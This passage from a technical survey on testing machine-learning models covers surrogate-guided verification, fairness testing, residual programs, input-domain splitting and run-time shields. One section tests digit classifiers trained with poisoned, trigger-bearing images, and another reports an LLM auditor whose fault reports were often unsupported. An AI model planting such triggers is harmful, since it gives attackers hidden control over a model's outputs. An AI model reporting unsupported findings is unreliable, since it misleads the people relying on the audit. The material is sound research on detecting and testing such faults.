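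Pruning branches instead takes the conditions that the two inputs satisfied in the tree and reverses them one at a time. In the loan example, the first applicant has a contract below 10 and an income of at least 30, and the second has a contract of at least 10 and an income below 50. Reversing any one of these four conditions makes the query unsatisfiable, because only one combination of rules violates weak monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity the incomes may differ, and two of the four reversals lead to new kinds of violation. For instance, if the second contract must be below 10, Z3 can pair an applicant with contract 9 and income 30 ("high") with one who has contract 9 and income 20 ("no").

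The experimental results matched this small case. When Sharma and Wehrheim let the tool continue past the first violation, branch pruning generally had the higher hit rate for strong monotonicity, and instance pruning for weak monotonicity.

### Ninety models

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of classifier on ten public data sets. Eight were standard algorithms, and the ninth was LightGBM with a setting meant to enforce monotonicity. They tested for weak monotonicity in a group of features, any of which could rise while all the others stayed fixed. For a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, the group was age, weekly working hours, capital gains and education.

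They compared their method with two others, each limited to 1,000 test pairs. Property-based testing, using the tool Hypothesis, generates inputs that meet the assumption and checks the assertion on each. Adaptive random testing generates a pool of random pairs at each step and keeps the pair farthest from those already chosen, so the tests spread out.

Verification-based testing found monotonicity violations in 68 of the 90 models, adaptive random testing in 58 and property-based testing in 42. Nobody knows how many of the models are monotone, but every reported violation is genuine because the model's own outputs show it. The advantage over adaptive random testing was largest for naive Bayes models (7 to 4), and the two methods tied on nearest-neighbour, logistic-regression and random-forest models.

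Verification-based testing found violations in two of the ten LightGBM models, and the other methods found none. Training had removed most violations from these models, so random pairs had little chance of revealing one. The surrogate needed an average of 35 rounds of retraining for one of the two models and 18 for the other. This suggests that the first trees were of little use and that the method found the violations mainly because it kept correcting the surrogate.

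The method usually needed little retraining on the 68 models where it succeeded. Sharma and Wehrheim count 27 models that needed none (their table of rounded averages has 29 zeros), and only seven needed more than ten rounds on average. They conclude that the trees approximate the models well enough. But the counts cover only the successes, and the harm from a poor approximation would show up in the other 22 models.

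The method was also the fastest on every model and needed the fewest test pairs, although that count excludes the queries used to train the first tree. Those queries hardly matter for a small classifier on the tester's own computer, but counting them could reverse the ranking for a model whose owner charges for each call.

### The violations that the surrogate missed

For nine models, at least one rival method found a violation and verification-based testing found none. Six of these models were trained on the ERA data set and three on ESL. The models trained on these sets predicted poorly, with accuracy below 0.62 even on their training data, and below 0.3 for ERA. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that when data are this hard to learn from, a decision tree generalises differently from the model it is supposed to imitate.

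That may well be right, but accuracy is indirect evidence for it. Accuracy measures how well the model predicts the labels in the data, not how well the tree predicts the model. A very inaccurate model can be easy to copy. Sharma and Wehrheim did not report how often the trees and the models agreed.

The violations in these nine models cannot have been very rare, since undirected methods found them within 1,000 pairs. The surrogate directed the search away from faults that random testing could reach, so a tester should keep part of the query budget for random pairs. Some of these tests need few or no extra queries, because the queries that train the surrogate can also test any property of a single input, and each can supply one of the two outputs needed to test a property of a pair.

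Including the nine, 77 of the 90 models have a known violation. Eight of the other 13 are LightGBM models, which may be monotone.

### Neural-network surrogates and other properties

MLCheck, whose specification language came up earlier, applies the same loop to any property written with Assume and Assert. Sharma and colleagues also added a second kind of surrogate, a small ReLU network that by default has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. For a property of two inputs, the solver has to resolve 40 either/or choices, however large the model under test is. To simplify the solver's arithmetic, the tool limits the surrogate's weights to values between −10 and 10 with three decimal places. Such rounding could invalidate a proof, but MLCheck checks every counterexample on the model under test, so here the rounding can only make the surrogate a slightly worse guide.

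In their first experiments, Sharma and colleagues compared MLCheck with two specialised fairness testers, SG and AEQUITAS. They tested individual fairness with respect to gender on the Adult (the income data) and German credit data sets. Like MLCheck, SG runs a solver on decision-tree rules, but it takes the rules from local explanations of single predictions instead of from a tree for the whole model. The table gives the number of violating pairs each tool found, averaged over 20 runs and rounded.

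| Model under test | MLCheck, tree surrogate | MLCheck, network surrogate | SG | AEQUITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: logistic regression | 102 | 65 | 30 | 91 |
| Adult: decision tree | 214 | 64 | 225 | 112 |
| Adult: naive Bayes | 38 | 70 | 24 | 0 |
| Adult: random forest | 166 | 51 | 20 | 158 |
| Adult: fairness-aware 1 | 0 | 6 | could not run | could not run |
| Adult: fairness-aware 2 | 81 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
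| Credit: logistic regression | 145 | 79 | 63 | 63 |
| Credit: decision tree | 396 | 18 | 239 | 19 |
| Credit: naive Bayes | 3 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Credit: random forest | 155 | 69 | 251 | 10 |
| Credit: fairness-aware 1 | 0 | 20 | could not run | could not run |
| Credit: fairness-aware 2 | 121 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Sharma and colleagues concede one exception to MLCheck's lead, the random forest on Adult, but MLCheck is ahead of AEQUITAS there too (166 to 158), though the margin is within the noise between runs. SG leads in two other rows. Its lead on the Adult decision tree (225 to 214) is also within the noise, but its lead on the Credit random forest (251 to 155) exceeds it.

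A higher count need not mean more faults, because a solver that works through neighbouring values can produce a hundred violating pairs from one fault. Sharma and colleagues also switched off the option that keeps feature values within the range of the training data, so some of the pairs may describe applicants who could not exist. Whether a tool finds any violations is better evidence than how many it finds. By that measure, the most useful result is for the two fairness-aware models, which their developers trained to avoid discrimination. The network surrogate found violations in the first model and almost none in the second, and the tree surrogate did the reverse.

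The contrast was even sharper on images. Sharma and colleagues trained networks on 10 × 10 pictures of handwritten digits, to which they had added "poisoned" pictures. These had a fixed pattern of pixels in one corner, the trigger, and always had the same label, say 4. The property under test was that every picture with the trigger gets that label. A violation is therefore a picture on which the attack fails, and the more poisoned pictures there were in the training set, the harder such a picture should be to find. (An assessor who suspects a hidden trigger but doesn't know what it looks like would need a different test.)

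MLCheck was run 20 times with each surrogate on each of 32 combinations of trigger, target label, network structure and amount of poisoning. With the network surrogate, it found a violation in all 640 runs. With the tree, it found one in 11 runs, all at the lower level of poisoning. Adaptive random testing did far better than the tree at that level, but it also found nothing at the higher level.

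Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features. A tree splits on one pixel at a time, while each neuron in a network responds to a weighted sum of all 100 pixels, and a tree needs many splits to approximate that sum. The failed candidates may also contribute, because they all carry the trigger and the model gives nearly all of them the target label. After a round or two of retraining, a tree can fit them with a single split on a trigger pixel, and the solver then finds no more candidates.

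Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions*, later extended the tool to models that output a number instead of a class. They tested four learned functions against 11 properties, and MLCheck found violations in 31 of the 44 combinations, against 23 for property-based testing. (The printed totals are 30 and 22, but the rows add up to one more in each case.)

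### Choosing a surrogate and recognising a bad one

From these results, Sharma and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, the network surrogate beats the tree only when the model under test is a neural network. The exceptions include four of the twelve rows in the fairness table, where none of the models is a neural network. I can't see a simple rule that fits all the exceptions, and testers with black-box access may not know what kind of model they are testing.

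It is safer to train a tree and a network as surrogates than to rely on one. The same recorded outputs can train both, so the second needs more computing time but relatively few extra calls to the model. If only one is feasible, a tree suits a table with a few dozen columns, and a network suits inputs such as pixels, where many features each contribute a little. Neither is likely to work for full-size photographs, since Sharma and colleagues expect the solver to fail on inputs with several thousand features.

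The surrogate also has to be large enough to find faults. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining a model's decisions by reasoning over a decision tree fitted to it, uses a tree only three levels deep in one of its examples. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, which suits a human reader but is far too coarse for finding faults. In Sharma and Wehrheim's study, a tree trained directly on the Adult data had 4,673 nodes, which means about 2,300 leaves and over five million pairs of leaves for a solver to rule out or use.

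*ReasonX* also covers local surrogates, which imitate the model only near one input. They can be accurate there with few rules, but conclusions drawn from them hold only for that input. In a test campaign, a local surrogate makes sense once the tester knows of a violation and wants to see how far it extends.

A tester can check a surrogate by holding back some of the model's answers and measuring how well the surrogate predicts them, but a high average score can hide the faults that matter. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict the outcome of a stroke. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of 6 to 13 per cent of patients, enough to turn a risk of 50 per cent into 27 per cent. As a baseline surrogate, they fitted a standard statistical formula to each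 model's predictions. For each of the eight logistic-regression models, six of which had a flaw, the formula reproduced at least 96.8 per cent of the variation in the model's output, although it had no terms for most such subgroups. A tester who looked only at that figure would have accepted the surrogate and missed the flaw.

The behaviour of the loop is more informative. If candidates repeatedly turn out not to be violations on the real model and the retraining rounds keep increasing, the surrogate is wrong in the regions that the property depends on. The LightGBM results show that continuing can still uncover violations, so this is a reason to change the surrogate or increase the budget, but not necessarily to stop. If random pairs reveal violations that the solver never proposed, as with ERA and ESL, the surrogate has missed entire regions where the model violates the property.

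An immediate "unsatisfiable" result is the easiest sign to overlook. For 7 of the 90 models in Sharma and Wehrheim's study, the first tree was monotone, so the tool stopped before running any pairs on the model. It reported that it had found no counterexample, just as it would after 1,000 failed candidates. A test report should distinguish these two cases and give the number of pairs run on the model. When the loop stops early, the tester can train another tree on fresh random data, switch to a network, or spend the remaining budget on random pairs.

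### Why a proof about the surrogate does not carry over

When the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it has proved that the surrogate satisfies the property for every pair of inputs. If some pair still violates the property on the model under test, the model and the surrogate must disagree on at least one of the two inputs, because otherwise the surrogate would violate the property too. The proof is therefore only as useful as the tester's knowledge of the inputs on which the two disagree. The tester can use random queries to estimate how common those inputs are, but not to locate them.

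A surrogate trained on a thousand random queries has about a 90 per cent chance of having no training example from the failing region that filled 0.01 per cent of the input box. Nothing in the training data then shows that the region is different, and the solver may well prove that the property holds everywhere for the surrogate. The engineer has a formal proof but knows little more about the model than a thousand passed random tests would have shown.

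Retraining doesn't remove this gap. According to *Beyond Pass/Fail*, learning-based testing of ordinary software uses the model checker's result to decide when to stop. A learned model can in principle become equivalent to a program with a finite number of internal states, but there is no such end point when a tree is fitted to a function of continuous inputs.

A proof applies to the model itself when the solver works on the model rather than a surrogate. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) does this for tree ensembles that predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes, by writing the ensemble's score into the solver's formula as nested if-then-else expressions. An "unsatisfiable" result then holds for the model, apart from the rounding problems that affect all such proofs. The paper cites earlier work that handled ensembles of up to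 800 trees. Many models in banking and insurance are tree ensembles, so an assessor of one should ask for the model file before settling for a surrogate.

### Surrogates without a solver

Several successors from 2025 and 2026 keep the surrogate and drop the solver. Some of them test agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as a program that parks a simulated car. Each test is a full simulator run, which is slow, so the surrogate predicts from the starting conditions whether the run will end in failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on INDAGO, a tool that searches for starting conditions with a high predicted probability of failure, using either small step-by-step changes or a genetic algorithm. The paper adds a second goal of making the inputs differ from one another, which addresses the problem of counting the same fault repeatedly.

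*DreamTest* (2026) counts only novel failures. With a single surrogate and its best search method, it found an average of 10.2 on the parking task, 12.7 on a simulated humanoid and 7.7 on a small self-driving car. The best competing single surrogates found 5.4, 10.8 and 6.3. Random testing found fewer than one on the parking and driving tasks and at most four on the humanoid. When few tests can be run and failures are rare, a surrogate evidently helps even without a solver. However, if a heuristic search finds nothing, the tester cannot tell whether the surrogate has no violations or the search missed them.

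In Liu and Yang's study, OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra did the whole job. It could only run calculations and query the stroke models. It wrote a formula to imitate each model and listed the problems it had found. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs on average. The figure for neural networks was 94.1 per cent, the lowest of any model type. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

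A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which three kinds to look for and the language model did not. The language model also reported many other things. Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 of its reports against the stroke models, and 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real steps in the output that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model at all. Verification-based testing avoids this problem by running every candidate on the model before reporting it, and testers who use a language model to propose faults should do the same.

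### Counting model calls

Each of these methods must query the model under test to build its surrogate. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on testing language models for unfair treatment of different groups, measured how many queries this took in one case. The model under test was HateBERT, an abusive-language classifier, and the surrogate was a similar network with 110 million parameters, of which training adjusted about 1 per cent. The surrogate's estimate of the disparity between groups matched HateBERT's actual disparity only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. Since the aim was to audit with few queries, the project used the surrogate only to keep the chosen examples varied, not to guide the audit.

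Nomos, the tool for properties that compare several runs, works without a surrogate. It transforms existing inputs and calls the model on every version. Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests per property. For most of the violated properties, tens or hundreds of different tests exposed a violation, so a solver would have added little there. The tests found no violations of six properties, but four of these held trivially because they concerned features that hardly ever affected the model's output.

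It therefore makes sense to begin with simple tests of this kind, and to train a surrogate if they find nothing or if developers have already removed the obvious violations through training. Developers can also use the failures to retrain the model. When Christakis and colleagues restarted the training of their simulated lander from states in which it had failed, the number of violations fell in eight of ten training runs. The retrained model then needs new tests, because the old failures have become training data.

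Nomos makes every call that a test specifies, which is expensive if the model's owner charges for each one. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LaZ, an extension of Nomos that skips calls whose results cannot change the verdict. Before each call, LaZ computes the range of values that the remaining calls could produce and checks whether the property is already certain to hold or to fail. This check formally verifies the test program, not the model, so it works with black-box access.

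For example, the simulated lander should win at least as often from the easier start as from the harder one. Suppose that after 15 of the 20 games it has won six from the harder start and two from the easier one, with three games left from the easier start. It can reach at most five wins from the easier start, so the property has already failed and LaZ skips the last five games.

The order of the calls also affects how many are needed. One property of the digit classifier is that if it recognises a blurred image, it must also recognise the original. If the first call shows that it recognises the original, the property holds regardless of the blurred version, so the second call is unnecessary. The classifier is correct about 97 per cent of the time, so almost every test can end after one call. LaZ uses a tenth of the tests to find the best order, dividing them equally among the possible orders.

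Over 32 properties, with 1,000 tests each, LaZ found the same number of violations as Nomos and ran a median of 33 per cent more tests per second. It was slower on one property, by 2 per cent. It skipped 47 per cent of calls for the digit classifier, 16 per cent for the lander and 4 per cent for a simulated two-legged walker. For a property of two inputs, it can hardly skip more than half the calls, because it nearly always has to make the first one.

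Isychev and colleagues note that their technique could in theory be added to any method that tests properties of several runs, which would include verification-based testing. In the loan example, if the applicant with the shorter contract gets "no", the other applicant cannot get a worse answer, so the tester can skip the second call. Training the surrogate would still take the same number of queries.

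## Proving part of the input domain and testing the rest

When the developer or an assessor has the model's weights, a verifier can check the model itself instead of a surrogate. It will often prove the property on part of the input domain and run out of time on the rest. The completed proofs remain valid, so the tester can focus on the unproven part. The idea comes from ordinary software, where the parts are paths through a program rather than ranges of inputs.

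### Residual programs

A software verifier tries to prove that no run of a program breaks an assertion, a check that the programmer has written into the code. Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim pointed out in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* (2015) that if the verifier stops before finishing the proof, engineers mostly discard its partial results and test the whole program. Their alternative builds on conditional model checking, a 2012 method in which the verifier also outputs a record, called a condition, of the paths it has verified. A path is one route through the program's branches and loops.

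*Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers* (Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that reads an integer. If the integer is zero or more, the program multiplies its remainders on division by 2 and by 3; otherwise it reverses the sign. It then asserts that the result is not negative. The verifier proves the assertion for negative integers but cannot handle the multiplication in the other branch. A tool called a reducer combines the program with the condition and writes a residual program, in which only the unproved branch still contains the assertion. Because this is an ordinary program, any test generator can work on it.

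Czech and colleagues built residual programs in two ways. The first follows the condition and cuts each path at the point where the rest is already verified. The second, slicing, deletes every statement that cannot affect an unproved assertion. They tried each method, and a combination of the two, on seven small C programs, using a partial run of the verifier CPAchecker followed by the test generator KLEE. The table shows their total results.

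| What KLEE worked on | Tests generated, seven programs | Programs on which this was fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Complete program | 131 | 4 |
| Residual program from the condition | 179 | 1 |
| Residual program from slicing | 93 | 1 |
| Both methods combined | 121 | 1 |

Slicing cut the number of tests by 29 per cent. Following the condition increased the number, because the verifier unrolls loops and the residual program contains the extra branches. On four of the seven programs, ignoring the verifier's results and testing everything took the least total time. Czech and colleagues attribute this to the slow construction of the residual programs and to KLEE's good performance even on programs much larger than these. Their explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not yet show a saving in time as well as in tests.

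Beyer and colleagues ran a larger experiment on 480 programs with known bugs. The fuzzer AFL-fuzz, which mutates inputs at random, found 96 of the bugs alone and 479 when run after a verifier and a reducer. With the same combination, KLEE improved from 277 to 477, and a third tool, Crest, from 44 to 476. These totals exaggerate the benefit, since the experiment included only programs on which some generator failed alone and succeeded in the combination. The three combined totals are nearly identical, although the generators performed very differently alone. This suggests that the verifier, which had up to 100 seconds before the generator started, found many of the bugs itself.

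### Proofs that rest on assumptions

The verifier in the first experiment assumed that integers never overflow, but they can in the small example. On a typical machine, negating the most negative 32-bit integer gives the same negative number, so the "proved" branch can violate the assertion. The residual program no longer checks that branch, so testing that program will not reveal the fault.

Most practical analysers make assumptions of this kind. In *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (2016), Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz therefore record the assumptions behind each proof and steer the tests towards runs that break them. In their example, a method adds a deposit to a bank balance and asserts that the balance has not fallen. Microsoft's analyser Clousot proves this on the assumption that the addition does not overflow. The tool inserts a check before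 the addition, and if the numbers do not overflow, the proof covers the run and the test stops there. This leaves only the test that causes an overflow, whereas without the check a test generator would explore six paths through the method and all the paths through two other methods that it calls.

Pex, the test generator in this work, uses dynamic symbolic execution. It runs the program on one input, collects the branch conditions that the input satisfied, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies a different combination. An inserted check adds a condition for the solver, which then stops generating inputs that lead only to verified runs. A second kind of check makes Pex prioritize inputs for which every later assertion is unverified.

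On 101 C# methods, the stopping checks alone reduced the number of tests from 637 to 515. With both kinds of check, Pex generated 535 tests, 360 of which exercised something unverified, compared with 336 without the checks. The number of failing tests rose only from 145 to 150. For the 72 methods on which every configuration produced the same number of useful tests, testing time fell from 210 seconds to 100.

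Those times exclude Clousot, which took an average of 1.9 seconds per method, or about 137 seconds for 72 methods. So the engineers save time only if they would run the analyser anyway, as Christakis and colleagues assume.

Proofs about neural networks usually assume real-number arithmetic. An engineer can record this assumption next to each proved region and run some tests there on the deployed program, starting where the proof has the smallest margin.

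### Splitting the input domain

A ReLU network also has paths, one for each combination of neurons that are on or off. A list of verified paths would be of little use to a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, because that tester cannot tell which path an input will take. Ranges of inputs are a better unit, and the procedure is a form of branch and bound:

1. Bound the network's output over the whole input box.
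2. If the bounds satisfy the property, mark the box as proved.
3. If they do not, run the network on a few points in the box and keep any that violate the property as counterexamples.
4. Split the box along one input and repeat from step 1 on each part.
5. Stop when the time runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size, and mark the boxes that remain as undecided.
6. Give the tester the undecided boxes and the counterexamples.

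Computing the bounds requires the weights, but the tester needs only the ranges and the ability to run the model. A developer can therefore withhold the weights and still give an outside tester a list of boxes. The tester has to trust the proofs, but can partly check them by running a few tests in the proved boxes. A single violation there means that the verifier has a bug, rounding errors affect the result, or the developer verified a different version of the model. Retraining changes the weights, which makes the whole list out of date.

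### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and the output

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property is that f never exceeds 0.9. The network violates it wherever x₁ is above 0.95, a strip covering 5 per cent of the square, and in two small triangles next to the strip, at the top and bottom edges, which cover another 0.25 per cent. A random test on the whole square therefore finds a violation 5.25 per cent of the time.

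Suppose the verifier uses interval bounds, the crudest kind, on a 4 × 4 grid of equal boxes. In one box, x₁ and x₂ are both between 0.5 and 0.75. The first neuron is at most 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and the second at most 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so f is at most 0.75 and the verifier proves the box. In the next box to the right, x₁ goes up to 1. The two upper bounds become 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25, so the verifier leaves the box undecided.

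| Grid | Undecided boxes | Undecided share of the square | Random tests there that find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 of 1 | 100% | 5.25% |
| 2 × 2 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 4 of 16 | 25% | 21% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 16 × 16 | 32 of 256 | 12.5% | 42% |

If the proofs are sound, running random tests only in the undecided share u of the domain multiplies the hit rate by 1/u, whatever the size of the failing region. This greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but rare failures remain hard to find. For a failing region of 0.01 per cent, the 8 × 8 grid would reduce the number of random tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of a hit from about 30,000 to about 3,700.

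If the verifier starts with the whole square and divides only the undecided boxes into quarters, it reaches the same result by bounding 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 29 boxes instead of all 64.

### Undecided boxes that contain no failure

The step from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 gains nothing, because the interval bounds fail on all 16 boxes with x₁ between 0.875 and 0.9375. Only two of these contain a violation. In 12 of the other 14, both neurons are always on, so the network computes

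(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − 1

which is at most 0.875 there. Interval bounds give 0.9375 because they treat the two neurons separately, as in the absolute-value example. Linear bounds would cancel the x₂ terms and prove all 12 boxes.

A test report would be wrong to call these undecided boxes "high-risk". The size of a bound is also a poor guide to risk. In the rightmost column, the upper bound falls from 1.5 on the 2 × 2 grid to 1.125 on the 8 × 8 grid only because the boxes get smaller. The true maximum in every one of those boxes is 1. Running a tighter verifier on the undecided boxes before testing starts is usually worthwhile, because any box it proves needs no testing.

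### How the number of boxes grows

An 8 × 8 grid is small because the example has only two inputs. With eight ranges per input, the five inputs of ACAS Xu give 32,768 boxes, and 11 distance readings from a robot's laser scanner give 8.6 billion. Even with only two ranges per pixel, a 28 × 28 pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

Splitting only the undecided boxes merely postpones the problem, because the verifier still needs small boxes along the edge of the failing region. In the example, that edge runs through 8 of the 64 boxes. A similar flat edge would run through 4,096 boxes with five inputs and about a billion with 11. The method therefore suits models with few physical inputs, or image models whose inputs come from a generator with few latent variables. For larger models, engineers can split only the inputs that tighten the bounds most and accept a larger undecided region.

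### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

A verifier can avoid this growth by splitting on whether individual neurons are on or off, and repeated splits form a tree. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look at how deep each path must go before the verifier's bounds are tight enough for a proof. They call the list of these depths the verdict boundary.

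A standard verifier finds each depth by computing bounds after every split. Ren and colleagues found that the bounds nearly always improve with depth. In four of the five networks they studied, the bounds never got worse along at least 97 per cent of paths, and in the fifth the figure was 72 per cent. Their tool, BMiner, therefore skips ahead by fixing several neurons at once. One version doubles the size of its jumps until it reaches a proof, then finds the exact depth by binary search. A faster version estimates the depth from how quickly the bounds have improved so far. On 500 problems, BMiner cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent, depending on the network, although the faster version took up to 17 per cent longer than α,β-CROWN on individual problems.

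BMiner generates no tests, but it helps testers indirectly, because a faster verifier leaves less undecided when the budget runs out. The verdict boundary is a set of depths in a tree, not a line between safe and unsafe inputs, so it does not show where to test.

In the worked example, splitting both neurons cuts the square along its diagonals into four triangles, and f is linear in each. A verifier can then settle the property exactly with four small calculations. It proves the property on the left-hand triangle, where f is zero, and finds a counterexample in each of the other three. Those three triangles cover 75 per cent of the square, so they would guide a tester much less well than the 12.5 per cent from the 8 × 8 grid. In a deeper network, the regions also have complicated shapes that the tester could not sample without the weights. Splitting neurons is often the quicker way to decide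 whether a property holds, but a test plan needs boxes of inputs.

### Estimating the safe regions by sampling

Finding every input region in which a property holds is harder than finding one counterexample. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), shows that the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, replaces the bounds in the splitting procedure with samples.

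The method turns the property into a single score that is zero or more when the property holds. In the worked example, the score would be 0.9 − f. It then draws n random points in a box, runs the network on them and notes the lowest and highest scores. If the lowest is zero or more, it marks the box safe. If the highest is below zero, it marks the box unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats. The ε in the name is the smallest side length a box may have.

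With bound propagation, loose bounds can only leave a harmless box undecided. ε-ProVe's sampling can mark a box as safe when it contains violations, because the sampled range is never wider than the true one. If 20 per cent of a box violates the property and ε-ProVe draws ten points, all ten will pass about 11 per cent of the time.

Marzari and colleagues limit this error with a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. With confidence

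α = 1 − Rⁿ

at least a fraction R of the box has scores no lower than the lowest one in the sample. The formula follows from a short argument. For the claim to be false, all n points must have landed among the highest-scoring fraction R of the box, and the probability of that is at most Rⁿ. The same arithmetic gave the earlier figure for a thousand passed tests, since 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 95 per cent.

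ε-ProVe needs only the model's outputs, so a tester with black-box access could run it. It does not escape the limits of testing, however. It arranges random tests so that their results describe separate regions, and each safe region comes with a statistical guarantee that allows for some violations. It also uses many queries. At 3,500 points per box, 4,000 boxes would need 14 million calls to the model, which is trivial for a small network on the tester's own computer and out of the question for a model whose owner charges for each call.

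### Guarding the undecided region at run time

Robotics researchers have used such regions to decide where a controller needs supervision. A shield is a separate program that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that checking every action slowed five navigation controllers by a factor of 31 to 40, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions. They therefore switch the shield off in regions where a verifier has proved the controller safe.

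Ordinary testing missed unsafe behaviour in the same five policies. Corsi and colleagues had picked them as the best of more than 250, and none collided in 100 random trials. For each policy, a verifier still found an input that would make it steer into a wall. When the researchers measured the policies again without a shield, the policies collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent.

To draw the map, the researchers first run ε-ProVe, then check every box it marked safe with the exact verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, they reclassify the box as unsafe. This order is sensible because sampling takes less compute than exact verification, so it can discard the boxes with obvious failures and leave Marabou only those where a proof is likely. The remaining boxes go to the shield, but they could also go to a tester. Some boxes labelled "unsafe" may be mostly safe, since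 ε-ProVe may stop splitting a mixed box and label all of it unsafe.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies the method to much larger models through a system called FEARL, which divides a robot's controller into two parts. A large model interprets camera images and instructions in ordinary language and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A network with two layers of 32 neurons combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action. The safety properties concern only the small network and must hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so a true property still holds even if the large model misreads the scene completely.

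In a simulated arena with two position inputs, ε-ProVe certified 99.4 per cent of the small network's input domain in 23 seconds. For indoor navigation with 11 distance readings, it certified 78.9 per cent in 25 minutes for one large model and 91.2 per cent in 45 minutes for another. Outdoor navigation has only three sensor inputs, but ε-ProVe took 55 minutes and certified 82.7 per cent. That task has ten safety properties, so the difficulty of covering a domain evidently depends on more than the number of sensor inputs.

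With a shield in the uncertified region, the robots violated no safety property in simulation. The shield replaced at most about 1 per cent of actions, but it lowered the success rate of one indoor system from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without it.

### When a sampled region is reported as a proof

Corsi, Kim and Fox call the certified regions "provably safe", but their stated target is 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region violates the property. The term therefore does not mean that a verifier has ruled out every violation. The failing region of 0.01 per cent in the earlier examples could fit inside that allowance dozens of times over. The 2024 method closes this gap by checking each box with Marabou, and an assessor who reads "certified" should ask whether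 such a check took place.

In simulation, ε-ProVe drew 3,500 points per box. With R = 0.995, the formula gives a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ of wrongly accepting one box, which would support a joint confidence of 99.99 per cent over about 4,000 boxes. For the physical robot, Corsi, Kim and Fox reduced the sample to 100 points and report 97.6 per cent confidence with the same allowance of 0.5 per cent. With those numbers, the formula gives only about 39 per cent for a single box. Their extended version of ε-ProVe may calculate confidence differently, but an assessor would need to see how.

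The allowance is also a share of volume rather than of time in use, so FEARL's safety guarantee multiplies it by the highest density with which the robot visits any state. If the robot spent all its time spread evenly over 1 per cent of the input domain, that density would be 100 times the average. For the indoor system with 78.9 per cent certified, the guaranteed limit on violations would then rise from 0.4 per cent of steps to 39 per cent. The real rate would probably be far lower, but the guarantee would no longer be very informative.

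### Choosing tests inside the undecided boxes

The simplest way to test the undecided boxes is to sample them uniformly, by choosing a box with probability proportional to its volume and then a random point inside it. The raw pass rate then estimates the fraction of the undecided region where the model passes, and a run of passes gives a statistical upper bound on the volume that can contain failures. Giving every box the same number of tests may find failures sooner, because repeated splitting leaves the smallest boxes near the edges of failing regions, and equal numbers concentrate tests there. However, the raw pass rate then no longer describes the region as a whole.

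How often the system will fail matters more to a safety case than volume. Tests drawn from the operational profile, restricted to the undecided boxes, can be used to estimate this. Suppose that in the worked example x₁ has a probability density of 2(1 − x₁), so that high values are rare in use, and that x₂ is uniform. The system then enters the undecided eighth of the square only 1.6 per cent of the time. Tests drawn from the profile within that region find a violation 18 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for uniform tests. They are less efficient at finding the fault, but they give a failure rate in use of about 0.28 per cent, which is 18 per cent of 1.6 per cent. The section on failure probability explains how to turn such results into a bound when no test fails. The weakness of this approach is that the profile may be wrong in exactly the rare conditions that the verifier left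 undecided.

If the only aim is to find a violation, a directed search is usually better than either. A tester who has the weights can follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. From any point in the rightmost column of the example, this leads to x₁ = 1, where f equals 1, so one search is enough. Gradients don't help where the output is flat, as in the left-hand triangle. A tester without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, which takes six calls per step for a model with five inputs and about 40,000 for DroNet's images.

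*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes another option, which needs no gradient. The method first uses the property to determine which output to increase or decrease. It then samples the input box uniformly, separates the best points from the others, and shrinks the box along a randomly chosen input dimension towards one of the best points. It repeats the sampling and shrinking until it finds a violation or the box becomes too small.

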